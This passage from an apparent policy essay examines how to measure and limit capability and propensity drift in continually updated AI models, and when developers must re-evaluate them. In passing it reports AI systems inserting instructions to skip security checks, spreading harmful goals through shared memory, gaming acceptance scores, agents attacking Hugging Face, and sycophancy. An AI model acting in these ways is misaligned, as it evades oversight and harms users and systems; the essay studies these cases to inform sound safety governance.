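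Internal measures can also lag behind behaviour. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) studies models that learned an artificial grammar and then trained further without some of its rules. It reports that the models quickly suppressed the deleted rules in their behaviour, while their internal representations drifted slowly. A provider that looked only at the representations shortly after an update could conclude that little had changed.

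### The distribution of answers

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how differently two models respond to the same prompt. Let P(y) be the probability that the reference model gives answer y, and Q(y) the probability that the updated model gives it. Then

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) × ln[P(y) / Q(y)]

where the sum runs over all possible answers. The result is zero if the two models give every answer with the same probability, and grows as they diverge. Its unit is the nat.

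Suppose the reference model refuses a certain harmful request 95% of the time, and the updated model refuses it 80% of the time. If refusing and complying are the only possible answers, the divergence is

0.95 × ln(0.95/0.80) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.20) ≈ 0.094 nats.

The order of the models matters. With the updated model first, the result is about 0.14 nats.

Nobody can list every answer a language model might write, so the provider samples answers from the reference model, computes each answer's probability under both models, and averages the differences between the log probabilities. Many commercial interfaces hide some or all of these probabilities, so outsiders usually need other tests.

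In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiment, KL divergence predicted forgetting much better than weight distance did. KL divergence measured on the digits that the network was learning explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. In their experiments with language models, which learned mathematics, science and tool use, it explained 71%. If this relationship held generally, a provider could estimate the damage to old skills from the new training data alone. The researchers do not know whether it holds for the largest models.

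Padmanabhan and colleagues found no such consistent relationship. They calculated eight correlations between KL divergence and forgetting, using two models, two sets of documents and two tests. Five were positive and three were negative, ranging from −0.55 to +0.54. Each correlation is based on a handful of training methods, so chance could explain much of the variation. Still, a regulator could not safely assume that a low divergence means little forgetting.

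*TMS* (2026) proves that, for a test scored between 0 and 1, an update cannot change the expected score by more than the average of √(2D) over the test's prompts, where D is the divergence on each prompt. If D is 0.02 nats on every prompt, the expected score can change by at most 20 percentage points.

This guarantee is too weak to be useful for long answers, because the divergence adds up over the tokens. An average of 0.001 nats per token gives 0.5 nats for a 500-token answer, and the limit is then 100 points, which doesn't rule out any change.

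The guarantee also covers only the prompts on which the provider measured the divergence. Suppose one request in 10,000 asks for help with a cyberattack, and the updated model's answers to those requests differ from the earlier model's by 2 nats. Those requests add only 0.0002 nats to the average divergence. A provider that measured divergence on ordinary traffic could easily miss a sharp drop in refusals.

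A harmless change in style can have the opposite effect, as two invented updates show:

| Change on one prompt | Reference model | Updated model | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses a harmful request | 95% | 80% | 0.09 nats |
| Opens its answer with "Sure" instead of "Certainly" | 90% | 10% | 1.76 nats |

The change of greeting produces almost 19 times the divergence of the lost refusals, although it makes the model neither more capable nor more dangerous. New formatting, longer explanations or a different tone could also produce a large divergence across millions of conversations. If a regulator capped KL divergence to limit capability, a provider might use up its allowance by making its model more concise.

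Answers can also change in substance while the overall score stays nearly the same. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2024) reports that after Llama 2 Chat 7B was fine-tuned, its accuracy on questions from another task fell only from 54.1% to 52.0%, but it gave a different answer to 32.8% of them. Most of the gains and losses had cancelled out. The small change in accuracy is the relevant figure for a capability limit, but a user who relied on the old answers would notice how many had changed.

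### Test scores

Since a step limit restricts capability, the most direct measure is performance on tasks that require dangerous skills, such as finding flaws in software or planning work with a pathogen. The developer or outside evaluators with enough access can run these tests. A test covers only the skills its designers thought of, and its result can also depend on whether the model refuses the task.

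If an update makes a model refuse less often, its score on a hacking test may rise even though it has learned nothing new about hacking. More refusals could also hide a real gain in skill. To avoid this, Anthropic committed to testing model versions without the safety training that could obscure their abilities. Both the reference model and the updated one need such a version, which means extra training for each checkpoint tested.

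Noise limits capability tests as well as refusal tests. If each version answers its own random set of 500 questions and both score near 46%, the usual 95% margin for the difference is about 6 points, as large as the gain from doubling compute in the earlier example. The provider could therefore mistake random variation for the effect of doubling compute, or miss that effect when it is real.

Scores also depend on how the evaluator counts. When Drake and Eberstadt repeated Betley and colleagues' experiment on the coding model, they found that 6.6% of its coherent answers were misaligned, or 4.8% of all its answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites work in which the rate shifted substantially when researchers rescored the same outputs with a different judge or threshold. A provider that replaces its judge should therefore rescore the reference model's answers, or it may report drift in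 a model that has not changed.

Repeated use can also make a test less reliable. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* warns that models could adapt to evaluations that a provider runs continually, especially if the results feed back into training. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which the scores used to accept updates rose while correctness on outside checks fell.

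### Saturated tests, indices and time horizons

A test stops being informative when models answer nearly every question correctly. Scores often follow an S-shaped curve, which a simple formula approximates:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(A − B))

Here A is the model's ability and B is the difficulty of the test. When A equals B, the score is 50%, and one more unit of ability raises it to 73%. When A is 4 units above B, the same gain raises the score only from 98.2% to 99.3%. A cap of 5 percentage points per update would then allow any gain in ability. Evaluators need to add harder questions before the old ones saturate and run the new ones on the reference model too.

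Capability indices combine many tests to get around this problem. The research organisation Epoch AI uses a version of the S-shaped formula in its Capabilities Index to estimate a single ability score for each model, the difficulty of each benchmark, and how sharply each benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Scores can then be compared even between models that were given different tests, and new benchmarks can replace saturated ones. Outsiders can calculate such an index from published results, and a regulator could cap the number of points between one fully tested model and the next.

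But an index reduces many skills to one number, so it may hardly move if a model gets much better at designing pathogens and stays the same at everything else. A provider would also have to run several large benchmarks on every checkpoint it wanted to score, and the uncertainty in the score could exceed the effect of a single update.

Time horizons express capability in a more familiar unit. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then fits a curve to a model's success rate on tasks of different lengths. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate. A step limit might allow the next model at most twice the horizon of the last, for example four hours if the last model's was two.

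A model with a four-hour horizon fails half of the tasks that take people four hours, so it can't reliably do four hours of work. Long tasks are also expensive to create, because someone has to pay people to complete them. If the longest tasks in a set take eight hours and a model completes most of them, it is hard to tell from the data whether its horizon is 20 hours or 40. Like an index, a horizon based on software tasks could miss a jump in a model's biology skills.

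### Gains outside the weights

All measurements of weights and activations can miss large gains in capability, because a system can become much more capable while its model stays the same. Goemans and colleagues describe several ways this can happen, including using more inference compute, the computing power a model uses while answering. They cite an experiment in which Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, matched larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini by generating many attempts at a problem and repeatedly combining them. In another case, DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

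Tools and scaffolding can have a similar effect. Google's Big Sleep gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, and the resulting agent was the first of its kind to find a previously unknown software vulnerability. Once someone publishes a good scaffold, others can easily copy it. Access to restricted data or equipment could add capabilities that the developer cannot test, because only a government may have that data or equipment.

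Goemans and colleagues acknowledge the objection that the base model limits what any of these methods can achieve. Big Sleep, for instance, used a model at or near the frontier. They reply that cheap improvements let more people reach a dangerous level of capability, even if the most capable systems depend on the best models. Both points matter for a step limit. The reference model determines much of what is possible, but its score can rise after the full evaluation.

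Stored instructions can also change propensities. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno with Hyperagents, a system in which one agent rewrites another agent and its own procedure for improving it. When the researchers included tasks that used untrusted security certificates, the system added a permanent instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tasks.

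The provider therefore has to test the whole system, including its memory, tools and standing instructions. It also has to set a fixed budget for each test, since a model with an hour to work may solve problems it can't solve in a minute. Goemans and colleagues recommend asking what an actor with given resources could get from a model in a given time. The answer will change as methods improve, even for a frozen model.

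A step limit should measure the difference between the current system, including any new tools, and the system that the evaluators originally tested, with the tools and budget they gave it. If the provider instead gives the same new scaffold to both the reference model and the updated one, it measures only how much the training contributed. A scaffold that made both models twice as good at hacking would not register as a change in this comparison, even though the product on sale would be much better at hacking than the system that passed the full evaluation.

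### A limit on capability and an alarm for propensity

Tests of dangerous capabilities are the best basis for a step limit, because they measure what the limit is meant to control. The provider should set a separate cap for each dangerous skill, so that an average does not hide a large gain in biology. An index or a time horizon can supplement these caps by showing broad progress that narrow tests miss. Effective compute is useful before a large training run, when there is no finished model to test, but it gives little information about a daily update.

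An alarm for propensity can tolerate false positives, since its purpose is to prompt a closer look. It should mainly track how often the model refuses harmful requests, flatters users or deceives them, always compared with the reference model under the same conditions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* has a useful design for this. It measures how far eight kinds of misaligned behaviour shift between the original and the fine-tuned model, and repeats each experiment with matching harmless training data, which helps separate the effect of bad data from that of fine-tuning in general. The paper also reports capability and coherence, because a model that has merely become incompetent can look misaligned.

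KL divergence can supplement these rates if it is measured on a fixed set of sensitive prompts, where a change of style matters less than it does across all traffic. It can reveal a change that nobody wrote a test for, but someone must still read the answers to find out whether the change is bad. Known directions in the activations can also serve as a warning, but providers should be careful about training against these directions. When Drake and Eberstadt steered a model away from the persona direction while it learned bad medical advice, its rate of misaligned answers rose from about 24% to about 50%.

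Weight distance predicts behaviour too poorly for either purpose, unless someone has certified that every model within a given distance behaves acceptably. There is also no general way to convert between these units, such as from nats of divergence to doublings of effective compute, so a drift budget needs a separate limit for each capability and propensity it covers.

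## Limiting what an update can change

Besides measuring drift after an update, a provider can restrict the learning process so that the system cannot leave the tested region between full evaluations. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, part of a 2026 series on the forum LessWrong, describes updates as unbounded if a system can drift arbitrarily far from the checkpoint its developer tested before release. Bounded updates keep the system within a region fixed in advance.

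The post also distinguishes legible updates, such as notes in plain English, from opaque ones, such as most changes to weights. Like the distinction between bounded and unbounded updates, this is a matter of degree. A readable memory can grow without limit, and a tightly limited change to billions of weights may still be impossible to read. The post identifies learning that is both unbounded and opaque as the greatest worry, and expresses the hope that companies will not release such systems to the public.

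If every model inside the region were acceptable, a provider could update freely within it between evaluations. The provider would need a boundary that training cannot cross, and evidence that every model inside it is acceptable, which is harder to get than the boundary.

### Penalties on important weights

Elastic weight consolidation, a method from 2017, makes it costly to change the weights on which old skills depend. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) adapts it to protect a model's safety training during fine-tuning. In the standard formula, training minimises

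L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here L_new is the error on the new task, θᵢ* is the value of weight i before the update, and Fᵢ is an estimate of how strongly the model's old answers depend on that weight. The developer chooses λ, the strength of the penalty. A high λ protects old skills but makes new ones harder to learn.

If moving a weight by a small distance d lowers the new-task error by g × d, the gain and the penalty balance at d = g/(λFᵢ). If λ is 10 and g is 1, a weight with an importance of 100 moves by 0.001, and one with an importance of 1 moves by 0.1. But if g is ten times larger, both weights move ten times as far. The penalty discourages large changes but sets no limit on their size. And if the provider resets θᵢ* to the latest checkpoint after each update, the weights can move the same distance again every time.

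*Unforgotten Safety* also adapts a method called learning without forgetting, which penalises changes in the model's answers instead of its weights. The old model answers the new training examples, and training keeps the updated model's answers close to those. This requires no stored safety data, but if the new examples contain no harmful requests, nothing directly protects the model's refusals.

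### Small add-ons to a frozen core

For each frozen matrix of weights W₀, low-rank adaptation trains two thin matrices, B and A, and adds their product:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. An add-on of rank 32 has about 262,000, or 1.6% as many. *STABLE* (Hoy and Celik, 2025) cites work by Thinking Machines Lab showing that such add-ons can learn about as well as full fine-tuning if they are large enough for the amount of data.

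Deleting the add-on restores the reference model exactly, but this doesn't limit what the model does while the add-on is in place, because the numbers in B and A can grow as large as training makes them. In Drake and Eberstadt's experiment with insecure code, low-rank adaptation caused more misaligned answers than full fine-tuning did. Some providers also merge each add-on into the core before training the next one. The core is then no longer frozen, so the provider can return to the reference model only if it has kept a copy.

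### Certified regions

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, calculate a region of weights in which every possible model meets a chosen standard. The method has six steps:

1. The developer chooses a property that a program can score, such as accuracy on a set of examples, and a minimum score.
2. The program draws a box around the current weights by giving each weight a lower and an upper limit.
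3. It calculates a score that no model in the box can fall below.
4. It enlarges the box, with a penalty that grows whenever this guaranteed score drops below the minimum.
5. It saves several boxes along the way and calculates a final certificate for each.
6. During later training, it moves any weight that has left the box back to the nearest limit.

The third step uses interval arithmetic. Suppose one unit of a network multiplies the inputs 2 and 1 by two weights and adds the results. If the first weight is between 0.9 and 1.1 and the second is between −0.6 and −0.4, the output is at least 2 × 0.9 − 0.6 = 1.2 and at most 2 × 1.1 − 0.4 = 1.8. If an output above 1 means "yes", the result for this input is "yes" with any weights in the box. The program repeats the calculation through all layers, which takes at most four times as long as running the network normally.

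The guarantee holds for any training method, any number of updates and any new data, even deliberately harmful data. To preserve several tasks, the program finds a box for each and keeps later updates within the overlap.

The certificate needs a safety margin because the developer has only a sample of examples. For a score between 0 and 1, N examples and an accepted error probability β, the margin is √(ln(1/β)/(2N)). With 1,000 examples and β = 5%, the margin is about 3.9 percentage points, so the box must guarantee 93.9% accuracy on the sample to certify 90% in general.

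Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on a small network that learned to recognise five pairs of handwritten digits in turn. In the hardest version, the network had to tell apart all the digits it had seen so far. The method's accuracy was competitive with elastic weight consolidation and similar methods, but it fell as the tasks accumulated. Training on two tasks took 43 seconds, including 13 seconds to find the region, compared with 16 seconds for ordinary training.

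The loss of learning ability depended heavily on the shape of the box. In a separate test of the hardest version, a network confined to an ordinary box reached only 20% accuracy on its second pair of digits. When the researchers used examples of that future task to decide which weights to leave free, accuracy rose to about 73%, with wide variation between runs. Without those examples, the best result was about 39%. A provider that doesn't know what its model will have to learn next might therefore certify a region that leaves little room to learn it.

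The tests with language models were much more limited. The researchers took frozen models from OpenAI and other companies, which turned each text into a list of numbers, and trained a single layer on top to recognise hate speech. They certified a minimum accuracy on the first dataset and then trained the layer on five others. The certificates guaranteed substantial accuracy, though this sometimes made the layer slightly less accurate on the new data. They covered only this small classifier, and the language models themselves did not change.

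Certifying a whole language model would be much harder. The calculated intervals widen with each layer, so the program has to keep the early layers almost unchanged for the final intervals to stay narrow. In a deep network, those early layers may be unable to learn anything.

The certificate also covers only the chosen property, so a guarantee about one hate-speech dataset doesn't extend to flattery, deception or hacking skill. For a step limit, a developer would want to certify a maximum score, for example that no model in the box scores above 30% on a hacking test. The definitions allow this because they work for any numerical score, but Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certified only minimum accuracies. A hacking test also involves long answers and tool use, which are far harder to bound than a classifier's output.

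### Learning inside the rounding error

Developers often compress a model by storing each weight in 4 bits. Each stored code stands for one of 16 levels, which the software multiplies by a scale shared by a block of weights. Rounding to the nearest level discards a weight's exact value, so a range of values ends up with the same code. In *In-Cell Learning*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) call this range a cell and use it as space for new knowledge.

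Suppose the available levels are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the file stores a weight as 0.3. Any value between 0.25 and 0.35 would round to the same code, so training may move the weight within that range, except for a thin margin at each edge. The updated weight is

w = ŵ + M × tanh(u)

where ŵ is the stored value, M is the distance to the nearer margin, and u is a number that training adjusts through a low-rank add-on. Since tanh(u) always lies between −1 and 1, no amount of training can push the weight out of its cell.

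Rounding the updated weights with the original scales therefore reproduces the released file bit for bit. Liu and colleagues checked this on every weight they had constrained, about 24 billion in the largest test. In two long sequences of updates, one weight out of 1.4 billion left its cell, the range of values that round to the same stored value. The update is a separate file of 0.1 to 0.4 gigabytes for the largest models tested, and deleting it restores the released model.

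The guarantee does not cover the updated model's behaviour. Liu and colleagues say they do not claim that the release's earlier validation carries over to the model users receive. The models learned 83% to 99% of a set of real facts without any weight leaving its cell, so their answers must have changed. During one sequence of six tasks, the score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, fell by 13.7 points, with 8.2 of those points lost by the end of the first task. In another experiment, the researchers moved every weight back into its cell after an update's training had failed, but the model's perplexity was still about 2.1 million, far too high for the model to be usable.

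Liu and colleagues also tried to use the size of the cells to predict how far the model's answers would drift. Their estimate was too low by a factor of 16 for small changes and 383 for the largest, so even a strict limit on every weight gave no reliable limit on behaviour.

Learning also gets harder with each update, because a weight that has moved towards one edge of its cell has less room left for the next one. In sequences of updates to a model with 1.7 billion weights, each update after the first left about 78% to 85% of the room that remained before it. If each update left 80%, about 11% would remain after ten updates. Liu and colleagues estimate that such a model can absorb 2.3 to 3.4 times as much in total as it does in its first task.

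To make more room, the operator can round the updated weights again and release a new 4-bit file. Liu and colleagues treat this as a major version that the operator should declare and measure. Re-rounding lowered average test accuracy by 0.8 points and changed between 1% and 35% of the stored codes. A model of 8 billion weights still learned less each time, even when its weights were re-rounded after every second task. It recalled 76% of the first task's material just after learning it, but only 38% of the sixth's. It kept most of what it had already learned, partly because the researchers mixed old material into each update.

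A major version, like a new generation, would be a natural point for a full evaluation. Between major versions, the provider would still have to test the updated model, because the guarantee applies to the underlying file.

### Gates that reject bad updates

A gate, such as Cursor's regression tests, checks a proposed update before the system adopts it. Hoy and Celik's gate for low-rank add-ons accepts an update if a chosen measure of forgetting is within the limit. Otherwise, it searches for the largest fraction of the update, down to a tenth, that meets the limit and applies that fraction instead. If no such fraction exists, it rejects the update.

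They tested this on Qwen2.5-7B in 12 runs of eight updates, each of which taught the model new facts. One gate limited the KL divergence of each update to 0.7 bits per token (a bit is about 0.69 nats) but did not limit the total change across updates. After eight updates, the model was 1.56 bits per token from its starting point, more than twice the limit for one update.

A stricter limit of 0.5 bits reduced the total drift only slightly, to 1.46 bits, and hurt learning. Average accuracy fell to about 2.5 points below the original model's, whereas it rose by about 2 points under the looser limit. A gate that instead measured lost accuracy on earlier facts gave a gain of about 5 points with similar total drift. The samples were small, so chance could explain some of these differences.

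A gate can also be so strict that it rejects every update. Ma and Wu (2026), in *When Validation Stops Learning*, calculated how many tests a gate needs to show that an old skill has lost no more than 5 points, with at most a 5% chance of ever accepting a bad update. A common method, based only on the range of possible results, needs 4,229 paired tests for each of three comparisons, even if the old and new versions give identical results every time. A method that counts how often the two versions disagree needs only 117.

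To keep the total risk at 5% over an unlimited number of updates, Ma and Wu make the gate stricter with each update. By their formula, the 117 tests would grow to about 408 by the 1,750th update, which Cursor would reach in a year at its fastest pace. That number is practical, but it holds only if the two versions never disagree. Language models that keep training on user feedback will disagree much more often, and each disagreement increases the number of tests required.

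Ma and Wu tried several rules on a simulated robot that learned ten simple pushing tasks. They counted a missed opportunity whenever at least one proposed update met all the requirements but the robot adopted none that did. The rules could use at most 2,000 test runs per update.

| Rule | Updates adopted | Opportunities missed | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0% | 100% | 31.4% |
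| Always train on new examples only | 100% | 99.4% | 28.1% |
| Always train on new and stored old examples | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Range-based gate | 0% | 100% | 31.4% |
| Gate that counts disagreements | 37.1% | 60.4% | 59.6% |

The better gate let no harmful update through, but the robot learned much less than it did with stored old examples and no gate. This shows that a provider should count the good updates its gate rejects as well as the bad ones it stops. Gates may still be necessary in other settings, because the simulation made old skills unusually easy to preserve.

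*Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) gives a condition for when a gate helps on balance, which is that the good updates it accepts must gain more than the bad ones lose. Suppose 80% of proposed updates are good and gain 1 point each, while the rest lose 10 points each. A gate that accepts 90% of the good updates and 30% of the bad ones gains 0.72 points per proposal and loses 0.60. If it accepted 40% of the bad ones, it would lose 0.80 and do more harm than good. Adding a second test that also accepts 30% of bad updates would cut the proportion of bad updates accepted to 9% if the two tests' errors were independent, but would change nothing if both tests accepted the same bad updates.

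An average like this is suitable for ordinary quality but would be dangerous for severe risks, because many small gains in usefulness could outweigh a rare update that helps someone build a weapon. For those risks, a step limit would need a separate condition that no gain in usefulness can offset.

### Pausing and rolling back

The simplest way to limit what an update can change is to skip the update. But if a provider pauses learning whenever the system has used up its drift budget, the frozen system may fail to keep up with changes in the world, as Ma and Wu's robot did when it never learned the new tasks.

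Rollback limits the damage from an update that passed its checks but proved harmful. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists rollback among the safeguards an agent should have while it runs, along with versioned logs of its actions. Providers can also release a new version to a small share of users first, so that fewer people are affected by a fault before it is found.

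A provider that has kept the old checkpoint can easily undo a recent mistake, but this is harder when the harm takes weeks to appear. At one update every five hours, a problem noticed after three weeks may be 100 updates old, and going back that far would also remove every improvement made since. OpenAI faced this choice with GPT-4o and went back only one version, to a model that was also too sycophantic.

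An old checkpoint may also be incompatible with the current software around it. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot whose earlier method of grasping fails with a revised model or a new memory format. The operator should therefore save and restore all the parts as a compatible set. Even a perfect restoration doesn't repair a crushed object or a damaged gripper, nor does it recall an email that a software agent has sent or recover a file it has deleted. Rollback works best alongside limits on what a newly updated system may do.

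### Memories in readable text

A provider can freeze all the weights and let the system learn by writing notes. An operator can read the notes, filter out dangerous information before the system stores it, and delete entries if behaviour drifts too far from the reference model's. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* favours this form of learning for these reasons.

However, stored instructions can change a system's behaviour while its weights stay fixed, as the Hyperagents experiment showed. A store can also add to the system's capabilities. *Context Scaling* (Qiu, 2026) cites work by Shao and colleagues in which models kept improving as their searchable document store grew, and in some settings a smaller model with a store beat a larger one without one.

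Notes can also spread between agents. Several copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, may share one instruction file while working on the same task. If one agent writes a harmful goal into a shared memory, the others may adopt it. The LessWrong post acknowledges that text is riskier than weights in one respect, because an agent could copy its personality files to a new system without stealing the model's weights.

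The notes get harder to read as they accumulate. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes an agent with a gated memory of skills. Eight accepted changes added 51 skills, revised two and removed none, and 17 pairs of near-duplicates remained. The changes did little measurable harm. The agent became less reliable on 4 of the 42 tasks it had previously solved at every attempt, or 9.5%, while rerunning the unchanged system produced such lapses on 25.9%.

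That comparison also showed that the gate had little basis for telling good changes from bad ones. Two runs of the same system on 10 to 14 test tasks could differ by as much as 12 points in either direction, and all 18 rejected changes had results compatible with no effect.

Storing knowledge as text also has drawbacks for learning. Qiu lists four ways a system can fail to use information it needs: the information may be inaccessible, a summary may distort it, the software may not select it, or the model may ignore it. Storing knowledge in the weights avoids the first three problems once training has succeeded.

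### Whether bounded learning is enough

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that text memory cannot support what he calls open-ended continual learning. He means something like human history since 30,000 BC, in which people invented new fields and then built others on them. An AI system would have to do this without human input. Byrnes believes language models can't do it at all, but if they can, he expects they would have to keep changing their weights.

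He writes that there is "no way" text memory alone would work, because language models struggle with large bodies of interrelated ideas when nothing similar appeared in their original training. The model would have to work with centuries of new knowledge as material it was reading for the first time.

The LessWrong post, which quotes him, agrees with much of this for the hardest problems, such as mathematics or cancer research. But it describes it as plausible that readable memories could support enough learning on the job to automate most white-collar work. An office worker has to learn a company's procedures and customers, but seldom has to invent a new science. Qiu adds that however well a model is trained, it has to receive some information while it works, such as the current state of a program or a sensor reading. His paper reports no experiment of its own, and he concedes that his programme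 would lose its purpose if better access to such information stopped improving results.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much useful work requires new concepts, and existing experiments don't settle it. Liu and colleagues' models could combine facts learned from separate sentences, so even tightly limited weight updates can enable a model to do more than repeat what it was trained on. The researchers left open whether a model that had learned a new programming library could use it to write working programs, and writing such programs is still far from founding a new field.

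Even if Byrnes is right that the weights must change, a provider could still limit each update. It could let a model learn within a region, evaluate it fully, and then draw a new region around the result. This is how a step limit is meant to work. Over many rounds the model could move very far from where it began, but only as fast as the evaluations allow. Liu and colleagues follow a similar pattern with their major versions, but they don't know whether it can continue indefinitely, because the scale of the stored weights had grown by a third after nine renewals and showed no sign of levelling off.

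Competition could make bounds hard to keep. If unbounded systems turn out to be much more capable, open-source developers may release them, and companies may feel pressure to follow. The LessWrong post calls it plausible that, without such pressure, companies would keep unbounded learners mostly in-house, share them with trusted research partners and regularly release tested snapshots to everyone else. The public would then see a familiar series of frozen models, and a step limit that applied only to public releases would not cover the fastest-changing system, which would stay inside the company.

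## When to evaluate again

A developer whose model keeps changing, whether or not it has been released, has to decide when to repeat the full evaluation. A re-evaluation point is the moment when a rule requires the developer to do so, and a trigger is the condition that activates the rule. Developers have based triggers on capability gains, the calendar, release stages and danger thresholds. Most of these rules assume that models come in separate generations, and some might never require re-evaluating a model that improves a little every day.

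### Anthropic's compute and calendar triggers

From May 2025 to February 2026, Anthropic followed Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). Staff ran a preliminary assessment on new models, and on existing ones "as needed", to find out whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one that had undergone a comprehensive assessment. Either of two conditions was enough:

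- The model was "notably more performant on automated tests in risk-relevant domains", which Anthropic defined as "4x or more in Effective Compute".
- "Six months' worth of finetuning and other capability elicitation methods have accumulated", measured in calendar time. Elicitation methods are ways of getting more out of a model, such as better prompts.

The Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, could also order a comprehensive assessment. Otherwise, "no further testing is necessary".

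The two conditions lead to similar intervals. If effective compute grows by a factor g each year, it quadruples in 12 × ln 4 / ln g months.

| Growth of training compute per year | Growth of algorithmic efficiency per year | Growth of effective compute per year | Time to quadruple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 3x | 9x | 7.6 months |
| 5x | 3x | 15x | 6.1 months |
| 5x | 6x | 30x | 4.9 months |
| 9x | 9x | 81x | 3.8 months |

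The 9-fold growth in the first row comes from an example in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in which 81-fold growth would count as double that rate of progress. The calendar trigger comes first with 9-fold growth and also with 15-fold growth, though only by a few days in the second case. The compute trigger comes first at the two faster paces, so it would matter most if AI began to speed up its own development.

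These figures apply to a company that keeps training new base models. For a model like Composer, which gets no new pretraining between updates, only the calendar trigger would work.

Anthropic measured both triggers from the last comprehensively assessed model, regardless of later releases, which suits continual updates because small gains add up. But the policy set no interval for the preliminary assessments, and neither trigger responded to a change in propensities. If an update had made a model more flattering but no more capable, the policy would not have required a new assessment until the six months were over.

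Anthropic required a test after a fourfold rise in effective compute, but training did not have to stop. A footnote came closer to a true step limit. If a model was just barely below a danger threshold, the officer could restrict further training to less than a fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were in place. Anthropic also aimed to finish each comprehensive assessment within about a month. At 15-fold annual growth, effective compute rises by another 25% in a month, so it could grow about fivefold between decisions.

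Google DeepMind used similar units in the first edition of its Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024. The company aimed to evaluate its models for every sixfold increase in effective compute and for every three months of fine-tuning progress.

### Risk Reports every three to six months

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, commits the company to "publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months" rather than setting a numerical trigger for capability. Each report covers every model that the public can use on a chosen date, up to 30 days before publication, as well as some internal models. For each model, Anthropic has to report evaluations of capabilities and alignment. These reports do not accompany each new model, unlike system cards, which describe a model's tests at its release.

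A continually updated model would therefore come up for review at least twice a year, however small its updates. But if Anthropic changed the model just after the chosen date, up to seven months could pass before the next report. Anthropic also expects to analyse similar models as a group, so it might test one checkpoint and apply the result to hundreds of others.

Anthropic will publish an earlier analysis of a single model in two cases:

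- It publicly deploys a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public.
- It determines that an internal model could pose risks, from misalignment or from automated research, that significantly exceed those of all the models it has analysed. It then has 30 days to publish.

Anthropic decides for itself what counts as significant. It compares a public model with all the models it has analysed, so a long series of small gains at the frontier would eventually count as significant. But a small, cheap model could catch up with the company's best model over hundreds of updates without ever requiring an early analysis. Evaluators would have seen that level of capability before, though in a model that might have quite different propensities.

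The trigger for public models also depends only on capability, while the trigger for internal models depends on risk, which rises if a model becomes more willing to deceive. If a public model became more deceptive but not more capable, Anthropic could wait until the next periodic report.

Outsiders have a limited role in checking these decisions. About once a year, Anthropic will commission a review of whether it followed its main procedures. It must have an outside expert review the substance of a Risk Report only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, asks for one, or if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits important information.

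### OpenAI's danger levels and stage reviews

OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, sets levels of capability that require stronger safeguards. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, that its model Astra was the first to meet the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had earlier judged only that Astra might reach this level, and ran more evaluations before deciding.

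A level like this has no effect on small updates until the model reaches it. The framework's April 2025 edition covered incremental updates, but only those that brought unexpectedly significant capability gains. A series of modest gains could fall outside that rule if OpenAI judged each update separately. OpenAI was rewriting the framework as of August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

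OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a different kind of re-evaluation point, based on three stages that a model passes through: research in sandboxes (isolated computing environments), practical use by employees, and release to outside customers. OpenAI evaluates the model and its safeguards at each stage and requires a safety review before the next. This works well for a model that passes through the stages once, but an updated version of a public model is already at the last stage. It would face these reviews only if OpenAI sent each new checkpoint back to the start.

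Amodei's proposed legislation raises the same problem. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that companies would have to assess risks when they began training a new frontier model, when they began using it internally, and when they released it. A company could avoid these assessments by describing its next model as an update of the last one.

| Trigger | Effect on a stream of small updates |
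|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2: fourfold effective compute | Counts the total gain, but only from pretraining |
| Anthropic, version 2.2: six months of fine-tuning | Requires a test after six months, however much has changed |
| Anthropic, version 3.4: periodic Risk Report | Requires a review within about seven months |
| Anthropic, version 3.4: "significantly more capable" public model | Counts the total gain, if Anthropic judges it significant |
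| OpenAI: danger level | None until the model reaches the level |
| OpenAI: stage review | None, unless each version starts again in research |
| Amodei's proposal: new frontier model | None, unless an update counts as a new model |

Only the calendar rules are certain to apply to a stream of small updates, and they allow any amount of change in the meantime.

### Before training continues

A model can do harm before anyone releases it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and the company concluded afterward that it should not rely on sandboxes alone to contain highly capable models. A full evaluation required only at release would come too late to prevent such an incident.

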